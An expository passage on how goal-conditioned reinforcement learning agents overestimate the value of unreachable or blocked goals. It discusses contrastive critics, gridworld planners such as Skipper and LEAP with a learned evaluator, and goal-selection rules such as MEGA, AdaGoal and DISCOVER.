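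Planning agents search through many more options. LEAP, one of the planners that Zhao and colleagues study, looks for a sequence of subgoals that leads to the final goal. If an unreachable subgoal seems close to both the start and the final goal, the planner can mistake it for a shortcut and commit to a sequence that is "too good to be true". Longer sequences are also more likely to include an unreachable subgoal. If one proposed subgoal in twenty is unreachable, a sequence of five contains at least one about 23% of the time, even before accounting for the way the search favours overestimates.

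An agent that overestimates a push is more likely to try it, and so may discover its mistake if it can still act. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot test the push this way. Some methods for that setting deliberately lower the values of alternative actions. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) mentions the "conservative action negatives" of one such method, Actionable Models.

### Contrastive critics

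Contrastive learning gives the agent many more negative examples. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a network called the critic to distinguish positive from negative pairs. Each pair combines a state and action with a goal. The goal in a positive pair is a state that came later on the same path, with nearer states more likely to be chosen, while the goal in a negative pair is a state drawn from the whole record.

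The critic outputs a score f, which a sigmoid function σ turns into the probability that the pair is positive. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible critic satisfies

σ(f) = p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)],

where p(g | s, a) is the discounted frequency with which g follows this state and action, and p(g) is its overall frequency among the goals. Solving for f gives

f(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g).

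This helps with blocked goals that the agent has visited. Suppose the agent has often been in cell 8, but only in episodes that started there. If cell 8 is the goal and the agent is in cell 5, p(g) is above zero but p(g | s, a) is zero, so training pushes the score toward minus infinity. The version of the method in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) reuses each goal in a training batch as a negative example for all the other pairs, so a batch of 256 pairs gives each state and action 255 negative examples.

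If the agent has never visited cell 8, both frequencies are zero and the formula becomes log 0 − log 0, which is undefined. Cell 8 appears in no positive or negative pairs, so a perfectly trained critic could give it any score. The policy doesn't train on cell 8 either, because its training goals are drawn from the record. If a user commands cell 8, both networks have to extrapolate, as they do in the later experiments that command a single goal from the start.

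The second term, log p(g), also makes scores misleading for choosing between goals, because it favours rare ones. It doesn't affect the choice between actions for a single goal, since it is the same for all of them. A goal that occurs 20% of the time, both overall and after the current action, scores 0. A goal whose frequency rises from 0.1% overall to 1% after the action scores log 10, or about 2.3, although it is 20 times less likely to follow.

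### Paths cut short by failure

Contrastive critics can also overestimate goals that the agent has achieved. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, study tasks in which a failure, such as a robot falling over, ends the episode. The value of a goal here is the discounted share of future time the robot spends there, with a weight of (1 − γ)γ^(h−1) for the h-th step ahead. On an endless path, these weights add up to 1. If only L steps remain before the robot falls, they add up to

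(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)γ + … + (1 − γ)γ^(L−1) = 1 − γ^L.

The missing γ^L is the future that the robot lost by falling.

The critic's training does not account for this loss. It draws every positive example from the L surviving states, which amounts to dividing their weights by 1 − γ^L so they sum to 1 again. If μ is the discounted time at the goal on one path, the critic learns the average of μ/(1 − γ^L), whereas the true value is the average of μ. The divisor is never above 1, so the learned value is never too low. At γ = 0.99, the division multiplies the value by about 10 for a path of 10 steps, 1.6 for 100 steps and almost exactly 1 for 1,000 steps.

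This can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose one action leads the robot to fall after ten steps, the last five of which it spends at the goal. The action's true value is 0.05, but the critic learns 0.49. Another action brings the robot to the goal only at step 100, but the robot stays there for the rest of a 1,000-step episode. The critic correctly learns a value of 0.37 for this action, so it ranks the action that leads to a fall above the safe one.

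To correct the bias, Li and colleagues weight each path by 1 − γ^L when training the critic. They also train a small network to predict the surviving share Z for each state and action, and the policy then maximises f + log Z. They compared this with the uncorrected method on twelve simulated robot tasks, several of which they had made harder with slippery ground and weaker motors. Robots trained with the corrected method spent more time at the goal in all twelve. In one task with a humanoid robot and pitfalls, the average time at the goal rose from 8 to 474 steps out of 1,000.

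Most of the gain came from the second correction. In a test on another humanoid task, weighting the critic's training alone raised time at the goal from 14 to 28 steps, while log Z alone raised it to 289. In a task with a four-legged robot, the uncorrected method reached the goal in 87% of episodes, against 81% for the corrected method, but spent less than half as long there. One would expect this from an agent that undervalues survival, although the experiments measure behaviour and do not compare the critic's estimates with true values.

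The bias does not apply to a goal that the agent has never achieved, because such a goal has μ = 0 on every path, and dividing 0 by 1 − γ^L still gives 0. This bias also differs from the one in the door example, where relabelling selects the lucky outcomes of an action with uncertain results. Li and colleagues credit an earlier method, USHER, with correcting the bias in the door example.

### Updating every goal on every step

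For a fixed list of goals, Matthews and colleagues close the gap in the update. Their method, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), uses a network that takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of action and goal. Each recorded step from s to s′ by action a then moves Q(s, a, g) toward

r(s′, g) + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)

for every goal g on the list. Here r is the reward, and the maximum is over the next action a′. If reaching a goal ends the attempt, the second term drops out on arrival.

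Relabelling each step with every goal would have the same effect, but with 512 goals it ran 264 times slower than LEO. LEO was only 34% slower than training on one goal per step.

With all ten cells on the list, an agent in world B that has pushed at the wall will learn values near 0 for cells 6 to 9, even if it never tried to reach them. An agent in world A will learn the same values until the door first opens. Until then, its estimate for cell 8 from cell 5 is 0.14 too low, whereas extrapolating from familiar goals made it 0.71 too high. An agent that updates every goal treats whatever has not happened yet as impossible, which is correct for blocked goals but makes it underestimate reachable goals it has not explored.

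Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. The 512 goals range from collecting wood to standing next to particular monsters, and there were many that their agents never achieved. LEO succeeded more often overall than agents that trained on one or a few goals per step, but did worse on some easy goals, probably because the network has to produce an output for every goal when only one is needed.

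In the main experiments, the agents pursued only goals they had already seen achieved. When goals came from the whole list, every method did much worse, but LEO's lead grew. LEO can learn about other goals from an episode in which the agent pursued an impossible one. These results are success rates, so they do not show how accurate LEO's values were for goals it never achieved.

LEO's values also frequently diverged at first. The researchers attribute this to training on steps that the agent took while pursuing other goals, which the underlying algorithm could not handle. They solved the problem by passing every value through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. This rules out a value of 50, but an unreachable goal could still get 0.9. LEO has no output for a goal missing from the list, so it can neither pursue such a goal nor be overconfident about it.

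### When the estimate is too low

The corridor estimate of 0.66 assumed that the network continues the pattern from cells 1 to 5. Other assumptions fit the training data equally well, and some give an estimate that is too low. The table shows the error for cell 8, seen from cell 0, in the two worlds and in a corridor with no barrier.

| Output beyond cell 5 | Estimated goal value | Error with no barrier | Error in world A | Error in world B |
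|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues to fall by 5% per cell | 0.66 | 0 | +0.55 | +0.66 |
| Stays at the value of cell 5 | 0.77 | +0.11 | +0.66 | +0.77 |
| Returns to 0, with a reward of 1 on arrival | 0 | −0.66 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Returns to 0, with a reward of −1 per step | 1 | +0.34 | +0.89 | +1 |

The last two rows describe the same network under different reward conventions. If the agent receives 1 on arrival, an output of 0 is the lowest possible value. If it receives −1 for each step, 0 is the highest possible value and means that the agent has already arrived. Changing only the reward can therefore turn the most pessimistic estimate into the most optimistic one.

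A network's output on inputs unlike its training data depends partly on how the network was initialised. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) study this in agents that are not goal-conditioned in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. They train several networks and add a different fixed random function to each one's output. Training cancels these functions where there are data, so the networks agree there and should disagree elsewhere.

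On a simple curve-fitting task, networks with the standard type of random function also agreed in the gaps between clusters of data, as did an ordinary ensemble of ten networks. Networks with random functions made of waves disagreed, and their disagreement grew with distance from the data. Agreement among several networks is thus weak evidence that an estimate for an unfamiliar goal is correct.

In practice, agents can also underestimate their chances of reaching a goal. An agent trained only within short episodes never sees a state paired with a distant goal, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it may judge such a goal infeasible and turn to a riskier one. A contrastive critic can also give low estimates for a goal g because it mixes experience from all the goals the agent has pursued, and an agent pursuing another goal will usually reach g less often than one pursuing g.

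Matthews and colleagues expect values near zero for a goal that an agent has pursued but never reached. Collecting a piece of coal was such a goal for one of their agents, which never learned it alone but did when paired with a LEO network. LEO first learned a rough way to collect coal, and the other network then learned from those successes.

*C-Learning* predicts that values learned with hindsight relabelling will be too low compared with probability densities, which can exceed 1 while the learned values cannot. This is consistent with overconfidence, because the same values are too high when read as goal values. If a goal is an exact point in a continuous space and movements are slightly random, the chance of hitting it is zero, and so is its true value. Hindsight relabelling still produces positive values, because it takes whatever point the agent hit as the goal.

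Overconfidence about an unfamiliar goal therefore needs more than a lack of negative examples. It follows when these conditions hold together:

- Training leaves out the goal, or it leaves out the action on which reaching the goal depends.
- The network's output for the goal is high, either because the goal resembles achieved ones in the features the network uses or because high values are its default.
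- The goal is much harder to reach than the output implies, for instance because of a barrier that the features do not capture.

The error affects behaviour only if the agent has a reason to pursue the goal, such as a user's command or a search that favours high estimates. Failed attempts can then reduce the error, provided that training uses them as evidence about the goal the agent missed.

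## Gridworld experiments where the truth is known: planners that pursue impossible targets

Measuring overconfidence requires the true goal values, which Zhao and colleagues could compute exactly in their gridworlds. There they tested planning agents, which break a task into steps by setting goals for themselves. A neural network in the agent, the generator, generates states the agent could head for, which Zhao and colleagues call targets. Another part estimates how far away each target is, and the agent plans a route through the targets that look most useful. Every task had a solution, so any unreachable goal came from the agent's generator.

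### Two gridworlds

In SwordShieldMonster (SSM), the agent moves one cell at a time across a field scattered with lava. It must find a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster, and only defeating the monster gives a reward. The episode ends if the agent steps into lava or approaches the monster without both items. A difficulty setting controls how much lava there is, but every grid has a safe path to both items and then to the monster.

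The states fall into four groups: neither item, sword only, shield only, and both. The agent can't put an item down once it has picked it up, so after picking up the sword it can never return to a state with neither item or reach one with only the shield. This makes about half of all states unreachable, and once the agent has both items, about three quarters are. Many of these are states the agent was in a few steps earlier.

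RandDistShift (RDS) is a simpler version of SSM in which the agent always starts with both items and only has to walk to the goal. It has about a quarter as many states, and nothing the agent does can block a target. The generator can still produce impossible targets, so RDS isolates these, while SSM has both impossible and blocked targets.

Zhao and colleagues label the three kinds of target G.0, G.1 and G.2.

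| Label | Kind of goal | Example in SSM | Error that misleads a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.0 | Reachable | A cell the agent can walk to | Judging it unreachable |
| G.1 | Impossible | A grid with no agent in it | Judging it reachable |
| G.2 | Blocked | Any state without the sword, for an agent that holds the sword | Judging it reachable |

G.0 includes every reachable goal, so it puts unexplored goals together with those the agent has already achieved.

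### Training on 50 grids and testing on new ones

Zhao and colleagues repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. In the standard set-up, they trained the agent for 1.5 million steps on 50 fixed grids of 12×12 cells, all with a difficulty of 0.4. They tested it on 20 new grids at each of four difficulties: 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. In SSM, every test began with the agent far from the monster and holding neither item. It had to pick up both, and each pickup made more of the targets it might imagine impossible to reach.

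Training episodes could start in any non-terminal state, including states where the agent already has an item. This speeds up learning, but it makes same-episode relabelling less informative. An agent that starts with the sword never sees a state without it in that episode, so the relabelled data contain no attempt to return to such a state.

Unlike the agent in the corridor, an agent in these gridworlds sees the whole grid, including the lava and the items it holds. If it has learned that items can't be put down, it can infer from what it sees that a target without the sword is unreachable once it holds the sword. This is also true on a new grid, because the rules are the same. A wrong estimate in SSM is therefore a failure of training rather than a reasonable guess from missing evidence.

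### How Skipper and LEAP plan

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments in more detail, reports that about 3% of the generator's targets in SSM were impossible and about 5% were blocked. These figures are for a generator trained with the "future" strategy, which tends to propose states ahead of the agent. Training it on any state from the same episode, or on states from other episodes, produced more blocked targets, and no strategy eliminated the impossible ones.

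The planner Skipper compares many targets at once. It normally draws 32 for each plan, and 64 in SSM, so at these rates a typical batch contains about five unreachable targets. Skipper removes duplicates and targets that it estimates it can't reach, then thins out the rest. The remaining targets and the current state become points in a graph. For each pair of points, Skipper estimates the reward it would collect on the way and the discount for the time the trip would take. It then computes the best route through the graph and heads for the first target on it.

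Suppose the real route to the monster takes 20 steps, but Skipper estimates that an unreachable imagined state is 3 steps from the agent and 3 steps from the monster. The route through the imagined state seems to take only 6 steps, so Skipper chooses it.

That mistake requires two wrong estimates when the target is impossible, one for getting to the target and one for going on from it. Training can correct only the first. It can pair real steps with the impossible target as their goal, but no recorded step starts from a state that doesn't exist. Correcting the first estimate is enough, because the planner won't route through a target it estimates to be unreachable. For blocked targets, the record does contain steps that start there, so the estimate for going on may be accurate. For example, a blocked state next to the monster's cell really is close to the monster, so the only error is in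 the estimate for getting to the blocked state.

Skipper gives up on a target after 8 steps, which limits the time it loses to a bad choice. It also ignores links longer than 8 estimated steps. Zhao set the 8-step limit by comparing true distances with the agent's failure rate, which was near zero for close targets and rose steeply beyond 9 steps. During tests, Skipper draws a new set of targets each time it plans, so one unreachable target need not occupy it for the rest of the episode.

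LEAP, the planner introduced in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, is easier to mislead. It searches for a sequence of subgoals by generating a population of candidate sequences, keeping those with the shortest total estimated distance to the final goal, generating new ones that resemble them, and repeating. In these experiments, the search used a population of 512 and ran for 10 rounds. LEAP then heads for the first subgoal in the best sequence.

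One unreachable subgoal spoils the whole sequence because LEAP estimates the distance to each subgoal from the one before it. If the second of three subgoals is impossible, the estimated distance to the third starts from a place the agent will never reach. The first subgoal may be reachable, but LEAP chose it as a step toward the second, so it may lead the agent the wrong way. If the agent strays from the plan, Skipper still has the other targets in its graph, whereas LEAP has no spare subgoals.

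Zhao and colleagues first tested LEAP in SSM on 12×12 grids, but it failed so often that they found the results hard to analyse. Larger grids need longer sequences of subgoals, which are more likely to include an unreachable one. They therefore switched to 8×8 grids and allowed at most three subgoals.

The published comparisons tested a repaired version of LEAP. Zhao reports that the original generator, adapted to these grids, led to plans that almost always relied on unreachable targets. LEAP's distance estimates were also poor, even with access to true distances. Zhao replaced both parts with the ones used in Skipper, so the comparisons leave out the version of LEAP most prone to pursuing unreachable targets, although its failures are also evidence of how damaging such targets can be.

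### Measuring the error

Zhao and colleagues compared the agent's estimate of the distance to each target with the true distance. They set the true distance to an unreachable target at 16 steps because that was the largest distance the estimator could output. If an agent estimates that an unreachable target is 4 steps away, the error is 12 steps. Converted to a goal value with γ = 0.99, the same estimate is 0.96, while the true value is 0.

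The original Skipper trained only on goals from the same episode. Its estimates were accurate for reachable targets, especially nearby ones, but much less accurate for impossible and blocked targets. Zhao and colleagues plot the errors during training and describe how the versions compare, so their results show which versions did better more clearly than by how much.

They also counted how often Skipper chose an unreachable target as its next subgoal. Choosing at random would give roughly the generator's rate of 8%. We can compare versions of Skipper without this baseline. All of them used a generator trained in the same way, so a version that chose fewer unreachable targets must have judged them better.

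These measurements come closer than most to measuring overconfidence directly, but they don't establish a general bias toward it, because the only possible error about an unreachable target is to judge it too close. For reachable targets, the researchers report the size of the error but not its direction, so Skipper may also have judged some of them too far away.

### An evaluator that learns arrival times

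To fix this, Zhao and colleagues add a second estimator, which they call an evaluator. This small neural network checks whether the agent can get from a given state to a given target, and the planner rejects targets that fail the check. The evaluator learns from the agent's record without changing the rest of the agent, so it can be added to different planners.

The evaluator outputs a 16-bin histogram of arrival times rather than a single distance. Each of the first 15 bins gives the probability that the agent arrives after exactly that bin's number of steps, from 1 to 15. The last bin gives the probability that the agent takes longer or never arrives.

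A histogram of arrival times can distinguish targets that have the same average distance. Suppose the agent reaches one target in 4 steps half the time and otherwise never arrives, while it always reaches another in 10 steps. If "never" is counted as 16 steps, the average distance to both targets is 10. The histograms show that the agent has a 50% chance of reaching the first target within 8 steps and no chance of reaching the second that soon. A planner can also use the histograms to calculate the expected discount, by averaging γ^t over the arrival times t.

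The evaluator learns by moving its histogram for one state toward the next state's histogram, shifted one bin to the right to account for the extra step. If the step reaches the target, the arrival time is 1. If the episode ends somewhere else, such as in lava, all the probability goes into the last bin.

When a target is unreachable, no step ever arrives at it, so the probability keeps shifting to the right until it is all in the last bin. Fifteen passes over the record with this target as the goal would be enough to complete the shift if a table stored the histograms and the record covered the actions the policy would choose.

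### Training on targets the agent can't reach

The standard evaluator takes its training goals from three sources so that they include unreachable targets. Half come from the same episode as the step they are paired with. These goals are mostly close to the agent, and a planner depends on accurate estimates for short trips.

Another 25% come from PERTASK, which picks any state the agent has visited on the same training grid, in any episode. It adapts "random" relabelling to an agent that trains on several grids. It can pair a "sword only" state from one episode with a "shield only" state from another, which teaches the evaluator that the second can't be reached from the first. PERTASK also supplies distant reachable goals, which short episodes rarely contain.

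The last 25% come from GENERATE, which has the generator propose a target for a recorded step. The evaluator therefore trains on the same kind of target that it judges during planning, including impossible ones. GENERATE makes new proposals throughout training, which takes extra computation but keeps the examples up to date as the generator changes.

Zhao and colleagues compared this mixture with two others, each of which pairs same-episode goals with only one of the new sources.

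| Same-episode goals | PERTASK | GENERATE | Error it reduces most | Where it did best on new grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | Blocked targets | Skipper in SSM |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Impossible targets | LEAP in SSM, Skipper in RDS |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | Both, as a compromise | None of these three |

Skipper's results in SSM fit the missing-examples explanation. The more often the evaluator trained on PERTASK goals, the more accurate it became about blocked targets and the less often Skipper chose them. Training on GENERATE goals had the same effect for impossible targets. With each of the three mixtures, Skipper solved more new grids than its original version did. The mixture with the most PERTASK goals did best, as expected in a world where blocked targets are the main problem.

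In RDS, which has no blocked targets, the mixture with the most GENERATE performed best. The original Skipper already did well there, so it had less to gain. LEAP gained more from the remedy in RDS than in SSM.

For LEAP in SSM, the researchers counted the unreachable subgoals in the winning sequence. Average distance errors would have been hard to interpret, because a search with a working evaluator leaves few unreachable subgoals to average over. Both mixtures with GENERATE had the fewest impossible subgoals, and both with PERTASK had the fewest blocked ones. But the mixture without PERTASK solved the most new grids, even though SSM has so many blocked states. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GENERATE also gave LEAP more useful practice with reachable subgoals.

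The success rates are hard to interpret as a measure of the harm from overconfidence because each new source adds reachable goals as well as unreachable ones. A planner may improve because it rejects false shortcuts or because it judges real routes better. The success rates show that the change helped overall, but the counts of chosen targets are better evidence that the planners became less overconfident.

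Training on a single source worked badly in related experiments by Zhao and colleagues. When they trained Skipper's own estimator on PERTASK goals alone, it did fairly well on blocked targets and long distances, but it was so inaccurate over short distances that this version of Skipper solved the fewest new grids. Training on GENERATE alone made the estimator accurate about impossible targets, but it did poorly on other targets and on new grids. A fair test of any remedy therefore has to include reachable targets too.

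### Other agents and larger sets of states

The same evaluator helped Dyna, an agent that uses imagined states to learn rather than to choose its next subgoal. Dyna imagines where a single action would lead and updates its values as if it had taken that step. If the imagined state can't follow from the current one, the update can spread a meaningless value to real states. Zhao and colleagues cancelled the update whenever the evaluator gave the imagined state less than a 5% chance of being one step away. This improved Dyna's performance on the training grids in both gridworlds.

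In another test, the agent reached a target by coming within one cell of it, so up to five states could satisfy each target. A target was reachable if at least one of those states was. The agent collected its data by walking at random, so better planning could not affect the data. PERTASK and GENERATE still reduced the errors for reachable, impossible and blocked targets in SSM, and the results in RDS were similar. This is evidence that the examples themselves improve the estimates.

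The evaluator gave a negligible benefit in a short trial with a more complex agent. Zhao and colleagues added it to DreamerV2, which plans with imagined sequences of states, and trained the agent on Atari video games for 100,000 steps. They suspect that DreamerV2's internal representation of the game was still changing too much for the evaluator to keep up, but they lacked the computing power for longer runs. True reachability is also unknown in these games, so they could not check whether the evaluator was rejecting the right states.

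### Unexplored goals and goals nobody proposes

The agent gets unusually complete experience of the gridworlds. An SSM grid has at most 12 × 12 × 4 = 576 states, so the 50 training grids have at most 28,800 in total. Training lasts 1.5 million steps, an average of at least 52 per state. Episodes can also start almost anywhere, so the agent doesn't have to find its way to remote parts of a grid. Few reachable states are likely to remain unexplored by the end of training.

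An evaluator that wrongly rejects unexplored goals would therefore do little harm in these experiments, but it could do more harm to an agent that always starts in the same place. The evaluator predicts arrival times under the agent's current policy, so a reachable target that the policy never reaches gets the same histogram as an unreachable one. If the planner rejects the reachable target, the agent may never practise reaching it, and the error may never be corrected.

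The remedy also covers only targets that the agent has stored or its generator proposes. Suppose an agent in the corridor has visited only cells 0 to 5. Cell 8 can then come only from GENERATE, and only if a generator trained on those six cells proposes it. If it doesn't, and a user asks for cell 8, the evaluator has to extrapolate, just like the network it is meant to check.

If the generator does produce cell 8 as a target and the record includes enough failed pushes from cell 5, the evaluator has the same weakness as LEO. It will learn to reject cell 8 even in world A, where that target would have led the agent to keep pushing at the door.

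## Exploration benchmarks: how agents choose goals at the edge of their experience

An agent that explores by setting its own goals has to pick goals it has rarely achieved, because familiar ones bring little new experience. Its value estimates are least reliable for rarely achieved goals. If it picks one it can't reach, it may waste a whole episode, but if it avoids every doubtful goal, it stops exploring. Several rules for choosing goals try to balance these risks.

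### MEGA and the least familiar goal

Pitis and colleagues proposed one of the simplest rules, MEGA, in 2020. The agent stores the goals it has achieved and fits a density p̂(g) to them, which is high where it has achieved many similar goals. At the start of each episode, it draws 100 stored goals at random, discards those it judges unachievable, and pursues

g = argmin p̂(g),

the remaining goal with the lowest density. Each time it reaches this goal, it acts more randomly for the rest of the episode, so it often ends up somewhere new.

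The rule aims to spread the achieved goals as evenly as possible. Its derivation assumes that the agent achieves the goals it sets itself, in which case the lowest-density goal is the best choice. If that goal is unreachable, the agent ends up somewhere else, often in a place it already knows, and the reason for choosing the goal no longer applies.

The PointMaze test environment illustrates why an agent needs intermediate goals. A point starts in the bottom left corner of a 10 × 10 maze and has 50 steps to get to the top right corner. It discovers the walls only by running into them. A relabelling agent that always received the far corner as its goal failed to solve the maze within a million steps. As in the box-lifting task, relabelling couldn't help much, because the agent only achieved goals near the start. MEGA got to the far corner after about 2,000 episodes, or 100,000 steps. The best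 earlier method took about 7.5 million steps to reach a 90% success rate.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has 500 steps to walk through a U-shaped corridor. Directly commanding the distant goal failed here too. The only methods that solved the task were MEGA, its variant OMEGA, and one that picks goals with a predicted chance of success close to 50%. These results are success rates, so they don't show what value the failing agents gave the distant goal.

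OMEGA also tries the user's goals, with probability

α = 1 / max(D − 3, 1),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the achieved goals cover the user's goals. At D = 23, the agent tries a user's goal in one episode out of 20, and once D has fallen to 4, it does so in every episode. If the user's goals are unreachable, D stays high and the agent rarely tries them. But D is also high for unexplored goals, so OMEGA treats both kinds the same until the agent gets close to one of them.

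### Filtering by estimated value

MEGA never proposes an impossible goal, because it only draws goals the agent has achieved. It can still propose a blocked goal or one the agent achieved by luck. It uses the agent's value estimates to filter these out.

The reward is −1 per step, and the agent discards any goal whose estimated value is below a cutoff, initially −3. At PointMaze's discount factor of 0.98, this initial cutoff leaves only goals that seem to be about three steps away or closer. If the agent reaches more than 70% of its goals over ten episodes, the cutoff falls by 1, which allows more distant goals. If it reaches fewer than 30%, the cutoff rises by 1.

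An accurate value for an unreachable goal would be −50, far below the usual cutoff. If the agent overestimates it at −10, the goal passes the filter whenever a reachable goal with the same estimate would. Failed attempts can raise the cutoff, but this makes the filter stricter for every goal, including those the agent judges correctly.

The filter usually made little difference. It slightly slowed learning in PointMaze, but sometimes kept training from diverging in a task where a robot arm stacks two blocks. It helped considerably when Pitis and colleagues added the user's goal to the candidates. This makes sense because a goal the agent has never achieved has a very low density, so without a filter MEGA would choose it repeatedly.

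The stacking task also shows the limits of the filter. The table has no rim, so the arm sometimes knocks a block onto the floor, and the block's position there counts as an achieved goal. MEGA favours these goals because they are rare, but the arm struggles to achieve them again. In the open-ended robot arm tasks, the agent reached only about half of the goals it set itself. In the stacking task, performance began to decline after about 5 million steps. Pitis and colleagues conclude that MEGA needs a better measure of what is achievable. It isn't clear how far the agent overestimated the floor goals, since MEGA doesn't use a goal's value after the goal passes the filter.

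*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) still uses a value filter, which lets the agent choose only subgoals whose estimated value is above a fixed threshold. This filter accepts subgoals whose value the agent overestimates and prevents it from practicing reachable ones whose value it underestimates.

### Goals that the agent generates

MEGA's density depends on where the agent has been, whether or not it was trying to get there. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a density can't tell whether the agent will reach a goal when it aims for it. Their method, SVGG, trains a network on recent attempts to predict the chance of success at each goal. It then samples goals in proportion to

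p_skills(g) · p_valid(g).

The first factor is highest for goals of medium predicted difficulty. The second comes from a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns only from positive examples. It draws a boundary around the states the agent has reached and gives low scores to goals outside it.

SVGG needs the validity classifier because it generates goals instead of picking them from a record. It keeps a set of candidate goals as points in the goal space, moves them toward suitable difficulty and pushes them apart so they don't cluster. Without the classifier, a point could end up inside a wall or outside the map.

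However, the classifier can't distinguish unexplored goals from unreachable ones. If the agent has visited only cells 0 to 5 of the corridor, cell 9 is equally far outside the boundary in worlds A and B. The classifier also accepts blocked goals that the agent has visited from another starting point.

For these goals, the success predictor can make the problem worse, because its only input is the goal. Suppose episodes start equally often in two isolated rooms, and the agent always reaches a certain tile when it starts in the tile's room but never when it starts in the other. The tile's average success rate is then 50%, which is the kind of medium difficulty SVGG is designed to select. This problem doesn't arise if every episode starts in the same place.

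The predictor does help when the environment changes. If a new wall blocks a goal the agent had mastered, the agent's failures there lower the predicted success rate. This brings the goal back into the range SVGG samples, so the agent tries it again and its predictions can adjust to the change.

When goals are pictures, an agent can generate them with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short code and reconstructs it. The agent draws a code at random and uses it as a goal. An autoencoder trained on the agent's own record mostly represents places the agent visits often, so the goals it generates are mostly familiar too. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, change this with a method called DRAG, which gives more weight in training to pictures that the autoencoder models badly. The ideal weight is proportional to

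exp(ℓ/λ),

where ℓ is the picture's loss and λ controls how uneven the weights can be. With λ = 1, a picture with a loss of 3 gets about seven times the weight of one with a loss of 1. These exact weights can change abruptly during training, so DRAG has a second network learn smoother ones.

DRAG improved coverage in mazes and in robot tasks with walls, and drawing random codes was then enough to keep the agent exploring. But the new weights only change the share of the code space that rare states take up. They add no evidence about which states the agent can reach from where it is, and a random code may still describe a state that doesn't exist.

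### Disagreement between critics

Another approach is to train several value networks, or critics, and choose goals on which they disagree. Let μ(s, g) be the mean of their estimates and σ(s, g) the standard deviation. For an agent that starts an episode in s₀ and is now in s, three recent rules choose the goal with the highest score under these formulas:

- AdaGoal: σ(s₀, g)
- DISCOVER, without a final task: μ(s₀, g) + β·σ(s₀, g)
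- SUN: V(s, g) / n(g)

Here β sets how much disagreement counts, V is a single critic's estimate, and n(g) is how many times the agent has visited g.

Tarbouriech and colleagues introduced AdaGoal in 2022 for small state spaces. Their version considers only goals whose estimated travel time is within a limit. The estimates start optimistic, so every goal qualifies at first, and the algorithm gradually drops those too far away. The formula above is for the neural network version, which has no such limit.

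Critics start with different random weights, and training makes them agree only where the data determine the answer. They can therefore disagree about any goal the agent has rarely achieved, whether or not it is reachable. They soon agree about a reachable goal, once the agent has visited it, but they agree about an unreachable one only after enough failures to bring all their estimates down to 0. Yang and colleagues note that each of these failed episodes yields no new data. As a result, AdaGoal can spend much longer on an unreachable goal than on a reachable one it has not yet explored.

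As in the curve-fitting task, critics can agree where they have no data. If they all extend the pattern of values in the corridor to cell 8, they all estimate its value from cell 0 as 0.66, and their disagreement is zero. AdaGoal then doesn't select cell 8 as a goal, which avoids wasted attempts but leaves the error undetected.

A made-up example shows how differently the rules behave. The agent has four candidate goals, two of which are blocked.

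| Candidate goal | Estimates of four critics | Mean | Standard deviation | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tile | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rare tile within reach | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Blocked tile, critics disagree | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Blocked tile, critics agree | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 12 |

The rare tile within reach is the best choice. Without its filter, MEGA picks the tile with 10 visits, which is blocked. AdaGoal picks the same tile because the critics disagree about it most. DISCOVER stays on the agent's own tile at β = 1, picks the rare tile within reach at β = 3, and picks the blocked tile with the highest disagreement at β = 10. If SUN's critic gives the mean estimates, the rare tile scores 0.75/20, or about 0.04, and the blocked tile on which the critics agree scores 0.6/12, or 0.05, so SUN picks that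 blocked tile. With exact values, it would have picked the rare one.

### DISCOVER's sense of direction

DISCOVER's full formula also includes the final goal g*, which is the one the user cares about. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, choose the achieved goal g with the highest

α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)],

where V is the critics' mean. The first bracket favours goals that the agent can reach or that the critics disagree about. The second favours goals from which the final goal seems close, or might be close. The agent raises α when it reaches too few of its chosen goals and lowers it when it reaches too many, aiming for a success rate of about 50%.

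The second bracket depends on V(g, g*), which the critics have to extrapolate until the agent first reaches g*. Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that an agent that is overconfident about the direction may never reach its target. The disagreement term counteracts this by keeping other directions open.

The extrapolated values guided goal selection well in experiments. DISCOVER learned faster than the other goal-selection rules in ant mazes, point mazes and a robot arm task, with the largest gains in the harder versions. Another experiment used point mazes with more dimensions and measured how long each method took to reach the target in 10% of attempts. Methods that didn't steer exploration toward the target managed this in two dimensions but consistently failed above three, even with 50 million steps, while DISCOVER succeeded in up to six. A maze with ten positions along each side has 100 cells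 in two dimensions and a million in six, so searching in every direction soon becomes impractical.

DISCOVER could have achieved these results even if its values for the final goal were inaccurate, because the agent only uses them to compare intermediate goals. An overestimate of 0.5 for every g would cancel out. Errors that change the order of the goals matter more. If a dead end next to a wall seems closer to the target than the start of the real route does, the agent will tend to choose the dead end.

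In the harder ant maze, Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced V(g, g*) with values from a simpler agent trained on the same layout, and exploration became slightly faster. This suggests that better estimates of direction help, though the original estimates were already good enough to solve the task.

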